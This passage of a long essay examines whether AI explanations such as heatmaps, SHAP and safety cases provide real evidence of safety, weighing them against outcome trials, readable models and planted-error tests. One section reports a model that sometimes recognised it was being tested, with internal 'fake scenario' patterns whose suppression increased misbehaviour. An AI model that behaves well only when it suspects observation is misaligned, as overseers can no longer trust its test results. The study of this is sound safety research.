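| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV results gave the faulty model a clearly negative rating. Among uninformed participants, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model at 4, so the researchers' conclusion that no method was effective for this group is a little harsh. An undecided tester might investigate further and could uncover the fault if the company had time to spare. But a rating of 3 would offer little protection where one tester's approval is enough to release the product.

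The case for explanations before release depends on specialists, but only 51 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experienced engineers might do better, although the heatmaps would contain no more information.

These results are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had the photographs that contained the tag and could edit an image to rule out a false alarm. A model can learn a cue only if the cue is in its training data, so a developer who searches that data may find it. An outside auditor who tests the bleeding detector on scans from a different hospital may never see the printed label the detector relies on. Access to the training data could therefore help the auditor more than a better attribution method.

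### Searching thousands of explanations at once

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the earlier negative conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

Pahde and colleagues extended the approach of grouping explanations to medical data: photographs of skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some cues were already in the data, such as the plasters that often appeared beside harmless skin lesions and the rulers that often appeared beside malignant ones. The researchers added others, including a timestamp and a change in brightness. They then looked for unusual groups among both the images and the model's internal units.

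The researchers detected every cue they considered, but no single technique suited all of them. Grouping heatmaps by location revealed the black circle that a microscope leaves around an image. It missed the rulers, which appear in different places, so the researchers found those by grouping the images by the model's internal activity. They needed another technique for some of the strongest cues, which the model used so often that they looked like its normal behaviour.

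This is better evidence than a single heatmap, but the researchers knew which cues they had planted and which ones others had documented in these data. Detecting all of those cues does not show how many others they failed to consider. They also acknowledge that an unusual group may reflect sound medical reasoning that the model rarely needs, so an expert has to judge each group.

Once someone has identified a cue, explanations can help find more examples of it. In one study, researchers scored every image by how far the model's internal activations for it pointed in the cue's direction. They then looked at the highest-scoring images and found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. A developer could use the same method to find most of the affected images without inspecting the whole collection.

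Before release, false alarms are easy to rule out, because an engineer can test a suspected cue within hours by pasting it into other images. Missed cues are a bigger problem for a risk assessment. If 20 of every 100 models rely on a hidden cue and a search finds half of these, 90 models pass and 10 of those still have the fault. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a hidden cue from 20% to about 11%, a far smaller reduction than readers might infer from a report stating that "no spurious cues were found". The calculation also requires an estimate of how many cues the search misses, which a developer can get only by planting cues and checking how many the search finds.

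### Explanations in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases to combine different kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

Machine learning systems are harder to check than conventional software. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) observes that they have no clear specification, written in advance, to check them against. The paper's example system helps decide when a patient is ready to breathe without a ventilator. Nobody can write a rule for that decision as complete as the one for a drug-dose calculator, which can specify the correct output for every weight and age.

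Jia and colleagues show where explanations could enter the safety argument for this system. They conclude that explanations are valuable in such an argument but cannot establish safety by themselves. To see why, suppose the argument for a ventilator model includes these four claims:

1. The training data represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model.
2. The model's error rate is acceptable for each important group of patients.
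3. The model's advice depends on medically relevant factors.
4. Staff will notice and correct dangerous advice in time.

Explanations are most directly relevant to the third claim. If attributions suggest that the model relies on a patient's bed number, and changing the number changes the advice, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the model. If they show only breathing rate and blood oxygen, the claim gains some support, but the model may still rely on something the method did not reveal. The second claim has to be tested against known outcomes. The fourth requires evidence about staff, and the experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume it is true just because the screen shows an explanation.

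A more detailed proposal covers the British health service, the NHS, whose standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require a clinical safety case and a log of hazards from the makers of health software and the organisations that use it. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that these standards assume software with fixed, predictable rules, and do not specify what evidence about an AI model's reasoning should go into the documents. The proposal adds five checkpoints:

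1. When identifying hazards, developers examine which inputs the model relies on overall.
2. During validation, they check whether the reasons for individual predictions make clinical sense.
3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians test whether they can understand and question the outputs.
4. Before release, the safety case records how the explanations relate to the remaining risks and the measures taken against them.
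5. After release, the organisation monitors whether the explanations change over time.

Monitoring explanations for changes could be particularly useful. If a hospital buys a new scanner and its bleeding detector's highlights suddenly move towards the edges of the images, engineers can investigate, possibly long before anyone knows which patients had bleeds. Such a change does not prove that the detector has become less accurate.

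Gigiu illustrates the checkpoints with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Combined SHAP shares show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count, but little on breathing rate and lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients. The developers record the hazard that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms. They add data and retrain the model, after which the SHAP shares are better balanced and LIME explanations fit medical expectations. These results go into the safety case.

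The example does not include the number of sepsis patients the model missed before and after retraining. Balanced SHAP shares are a poor proxy for safety, because if age and white cell count predicted sepsis better in these patients, giving them less weight could cause the model to miss more cases. The attributions were a good reason to suspect a problem with unusual cases, but only a test on such cases could show that the developers had fixed it.

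Gigiu accepts much of this. The paper states that the framework is untested in a working NHS service, that SHAP and LIME can give unstable results, and that explanations should complement tests of performance, bias and safety. It recommends measuring how stable the explanations are and starting with lower-risk uses. But it also calls explanations "core safety evidence", which could encourage a safety officer to accept a plausible chart when the safety case needs a count of errors.

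### Examining the inside of a language model

Developers of large language models have begun to examine models' internal activations before release. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress them to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and described the results in the model's system card, a safety report published with it in September 2025. During behavioural tests, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which raised the possibility that it was behaving well because it recognised the test. The researchers found internal patterns related to fake or suspicious scenarios, some of which had grown stronger during training. Suppressing such patterns made the model misbehave more in some cases, although serious misbehaviour remained uncommon.

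The finding made the good test results somewhat less reassuring, but Anthropic still released the model. The finding was one part of an assessment that consisted mostly of behavioural tests, and Anthropic chose its safeguards mainly based on separate tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

Supporters of such methods can argue that no amount of behavioural testing could replace them. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in use. Lapuschkin and colleagues make a similar argument about image classifiers, based on two models that did equally well on tests but recognised horses in different ways. If researchers could identify every mechanism that could produce a harmful behaviour, they could in principle show that a model lacks that behaviour, even on inputs that nobody has tried.

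A guarantee of this kind exists for very narrow properties. The repair that resets activations along the direction of the tag gives the later stages of the model the same value along that direction for every image, so mathematically, differences along it can no longer affect the answer. This does not guarantee that the tag itself has no effect. Pahde and colleagues note that several internal units may represent the same concept and that one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. If the network also represents the tag somewhere else, it can still mistake a tagged car for a horse.

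To certify that a whole model is safe, researchers would have to know that they had found every relevant mechanism, but current methods mostly confirm or refute particular suspicions. They would also need a definition of safe behaviour to check the mechanisms against, and Jia and colleagues identify the lack of such a definition as the problem in healthcare. Even if researchers completely understood the ventilator model, they would not know from this how often it errs on a particular hospital's patients, or whether a nurse would be free to respond when it does.

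Guo and colleagues would judge methods that examine a model's internals the same way they judge other explanations, by how much the methods improve a specified decision. For a decision about release, that means having someone else plant faults in models, then comparing auditors who can see the internals with auditors who cannot. If an auditing team found nine of ten planted faults, a regulator would have some basis for estimating how many natural faults the team misses, though natural faults may be harder to find.

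## What a risk assessment could require instead of an explanation

An assessor who stops counting explanations as evidence of safety has to require something else, most obviously a trial showing that people are better off when the system is in use. The assessor could instead require a model simple enough to read without a separate explanation. A third option is to accept explanations but give them credit only for the extra errors they help reviewers catch in a test.

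### Evidence that outcomes improve

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI as it judges drugs, by whether it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium although they still cannot fully explain why it steadies mood. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) describes London's article as a reference point for both sides of the debate about explainability.

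The argument starts from how little doctors know about causes. When knowledge of a disease is incomplete, a theory of why a treatment should help is less reliable than a careful test of whether it does. For instance, surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises London's conclusion that accuracy should come before explainability in AI, because doctors have a duty to prevent harm and less accurate systems lead to worse outcomes for patients.

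Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 for thorough validation in place of explanations of single outputs. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the three accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. But they think explanations are little use for judging an individual case, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi also worries that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

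A Swedish trial of breast screening is an example of evidence about outcomes. In the trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomised about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one.

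The table scales the results to 100,000 women per group. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez reports.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 640 | 500 |
| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

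Screening with AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Measuring outcomes made it unnecessary to establish that the radiologists understood the AI or would recognise its mistakes, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed could still turn up in the count of interval cancers.

Even a trial of this size left important questions open. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with an uncertainty range from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed, as intended, that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but the rate may not have fallen at all. The trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Per 100,000 women, screening with AI found 140 more cancers, but only 21 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other additional cancers may have been caught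 early, and others may have been overdiagnosed.

Trials can also miss rare failures. Suppose the AI had a fault that occasionally led to a disaster, and none of the roughly 53,000 women in its group suffered one. The true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, by the standard rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, a programme that screened ten million women might cause more than 500 disasters. Explanations would not easily solve this, because a radiologist who met the fault once in 18,000 cases would have to recognise it the first time.

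A trial tests one version of a system at particular sites and at a particular time. Women joined the Swedish trial in 2021 and 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. By then, a vendor could have changed its product considerably. Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable, quote the objection that a model, unlike a drug, may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. During development, one model detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many images impossible to grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such limits would be revealed if developers disclosed how they trained and tested a model, and that a wrong answer can still come with a rational-looking explanation.

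Measuring performance after release would address the problem more directly. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not have discovered this themselves.

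Another objection is that a model's accuracy is weak evidence of what will happen once people use it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a tool that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recognised cardiac arrests faster and more often than the dispatchers did. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt suggests that they may have distrusted a tool that gave no reasons, but no study has investigated this, and its frequent false alarms could also explain the result.

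Other studies found similar gaps. In a trial that Sánchez reports, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on complex cases, but doctors with access to it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by doctors without it. Buijsman cites an experiment in which 181 recruiters did worse with an AI that was right 85% of the time than with one that was right 75%, apparently because they made less effort with the more accurate one.

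These results count against approving a system on its accuracy alone, but they do not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman expects good explanations to help, but acknowledges that most experiments with current methods found little or no improvement. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, there is no reason to reject it based on outcomes. The Swedish trial is convincing because it measured such results, comparing what happened to the women under each kind of screening.

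A system that performs well can also be unsafe if it has the wrong target. Sánchez discusses a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by using past health spending as a measure of illness. The algorithm was accurate when judged by spending, but hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An assessor could have spotted the danger by asking what the algorithm predicted, without an explanation of any individual score.

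Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between trials and explanations. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but argue that because trials are slow and expensive, developers could use explanations to discard implausible models beforehand. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading, because some medical tools do require users to understand how they work. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, since someone has to control the ways it can fail. This is a fair point, but it is a better argument for teaching operators when a device fails than for explaining every output.

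### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models. With such a model, nobody has to wonder whether the explanation is faithful. Rudin reasons that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the model. If people still need the model, the explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people reading it cannot tell which.

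Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, compared with 2% of forms for a model that needs two entries. A judge can also see immediately what a short rule leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

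Few people would object to a readable model that was just as accurate, so the case for requiring one depends largely on how often such a model exists. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for tables in which each column has a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find and correct faults in the data, which led to significant improvements. Buijsman cites several later studies that also found no clear trade-off. An assessor could therefore reasonably expect a bank to try a points rule before it buys a neural network, and to report how much less accurate the rule would be.

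A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable if people catch more of the readable model's mistakes. Suppose that in 10,000 loan applications the neural network makes 1,000 mistakes and the points rule makes 1,050. If loan officers catch 40% of the network's mistakes, 600 get through. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the officers would have to catch at least 43% of the points rule's mistakes to do as well.

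Experiments give little reason to assume that they would. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any systematic difference in people's estimates must therefore come from how the model was presented.

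Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people using the opaque eight-feature model, although the model was more accurate than they were. The first experiment ended with two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced both far too high. People who could see the weights were worse at noticing these mistakes and corrected the prices less than people who could not.

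The same thing happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. They suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartments, and two further experiments support this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than before. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

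The participants were not estate agents, and the first experiment used only two apartments to test whether they noticed the model's mistakes. A loan officer who applied the same short rule every day would hardly find it overwhelming. People who saw all eight weights did worst overall. This fits Rudin's preference for very short models, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that analysis. But the note that solved the problem described the apartment, not the model, so a bank could add a similar note to the output of an opaque model.

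Readable models may be more useful to developers than to reviewers. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight given to asthma. A trial might have revealed the same fault, but it could have harmed patients.

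The argument is harder to apply to images. A scan has many thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, so a developer has no meaningful columns from which to build a short rule. Rudin maintains that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and suggests reasoning from past cases for complex subjects. A bleeding detector like this might show the radiologist the earlier bleeds that a patch of the scan most resembles. But if a neural network calculates the resemblance, the radiologist can follow only the last step.

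Language raises the same difficulty, since no scoring rule can summarise a letter. A bank can still limit a language model to finding the number of missed payments and the total debt in an applicant's documents, then use a points rule to decide on the loan. Nobody would be able to interpret the language model's workings, but an officer could check each figure against the documents.

### Planting errors in the review queue

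A published trial does not tell a hospital how many of its detector's errors its own radiologists catch, or whether the highlights help. The hospital could find out by planting known errors in their work. Airport security services already do something similar, adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of harmless bags and recording whether the screener notices. For the bleeding detector, the test could work like this:

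1. The hospital collects old scans whose correct diagnosis it knows, including some that the detector got wrong and some that it got right.
2. It mixes a few of these scans into each day's work.
3. Software randomly decides whether the radiologist sees the detector's highlights and score or only the score.
4. As soon as the radiologist has decided, the software reveals that the scan was planted, so that nobody treats a patient because of it.
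5. The hospital compares how many wrong outputs, and how many right ones, the radiologists rejected with and without highlights.

The number of planted errors has to be large enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. A common approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of planted errors in each condition, p₁ is the share that radiologists catch without highlights, and p₂ is the share they catch with them. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 40% to 50%, n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385, for a total of 770 planted errors. A rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 in each condition.

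If planted errors made up 2% of the queue, the radiologists would have to read 38,500 scans. Ten radiologists who each read 100 scans a day would finish in about eight weeks. A small hospital could not manage this alone, but a vendor could run the test across several hospitals.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but some radiologists are more careful than others, so it is best for each radiologist to work both with and without highlights. Suppose the hospital instead gave highlights to half of its radiologists, and each radiologist saw 20 planted errors. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person, the test would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many planted errors as the formula gives.

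Suppose the hospital plants 400 errors in each condition and gets these results:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 160 (40%) | 200 (50%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The highlights increase the share of errors radiologists catch by 10 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 17. To work out what this means for patients, the hospital also needs the detector's real error rate. If 1% of its outputs are wrong, then in every 10,000 outputs the highlights would help radiologists catch 10 more errors but lead them to reject about 50 more correct outputs. By the harm formula, the highlights reduce total harm if accepting an error does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. A cautious assessor would assume only three extra catches, the low end of the range, which raises the threshold to about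 16 times.

The most serious objection is that planted errors may not resemble the ones that matter. A hospital can plant only errors that somebody has already discovered, and those that nobody has noticed are probably harder to catch. Planting errors also changes the conditions being measured. If the detector is normally wrong 1% of the time and planted errors raise that to 3%, radiologists meet three times as many errors as usual and may stay more alert. That is still far closer to normal work than the mammogram experiment described above, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong.

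Some errors are impossible to collect. A bank can plant old applications that its model wrongly approved, but it can identify few wrongful refusals because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. A test limited to wrongful approvals would protect the bank's money but would not measure harm to applicants.

Despite these limits, the test would provide evidence of whether human oversight works, which laws on oversight generally lack. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they cannot. Such policies can make matters worse by giving officials a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms and making it easier for agencies and vendors to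 avoid responsibility. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and have the public review both before going ahead.

A planted-error test could provide the evidence about oversight, including how often overseers do what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires them to be able to do. In the example, half the errors still get through with the highlights on, so the hospital could hardly treat its radiologists as the main protection against a dangerous detector. The test would not answer Green's other question, because staff can be good at catching the errors of an algorithm that the agency should never have adopted.

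### Reasons that people can contest

None of these requirements would have helped CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract, to challenge the decision. A trial might show that a credit model makes fewer mistakes than people do, and a planted-error test might show that staff catch half of the mistakes it does make. CK would still not know what had counted against her. If a company discloses the data it used, an applicant can correct a false entry. But she may accept every fact and object to the conclusion, for instance because a short employment record is weak evidence about someone returning from parental leave. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanations when someone challenges the conclusion rather than the data.

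A bank could measure part of this benefit by counting the refusals it reverses after applicants respond to the reasons in their letters. But some philosophers argue that people are owed reasons even if no decision changes. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors who cannot explain a decision fail to give patients effective and respectful care, even when the AI is reliable. Chan would allow opaque AI only for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources.

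The comparison with lithium looks weaker from this view. Blackman and Veerapen quote the reply that doctors who prescribe lithium may not know how it works, but do know why they chose it for a particular patient. These doctors can also say what would have changed their minds, such as the patient belonging to a group hardly included in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with an opaque model's training data in the same way. That comparison shows whether the model is suitable for the patient, but it doesn't give the patient a reason for the model's conclusion.

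A risk assessment might accept post-hoc explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate ones can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. But a patient or applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs the real grounds for it, and an approximation may leave out the decisive factor.

Buijsman suggests avoiding the problem by giving AI a different role. At one health insurer, an algorithm approves claims that score above a threshold, and employees review the rest without AI, so anyone whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who refused it. A sepsis tool can likewise suggest which tests to run instead of giving a diagnosis, so that the doctor can use the results to explain the diagnosis.

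This arrangement lets the algorithm stay opaque while still giving people honest reasons for a refusal. But the insurer's customers cannot find out why the algorithm did not approve their claims immediately. If it sent women's claims to employees more often than men's, women would wait longer and face more refusals, and their refusal letters would not show this disparity. The arrangement also requires a person to make every decision that someone might want to contest. When a model refuses an applicant automatically, as in CK's case, no employee has reasons to give, so the applicant can base an appeal only on an accurate account of what the model did.
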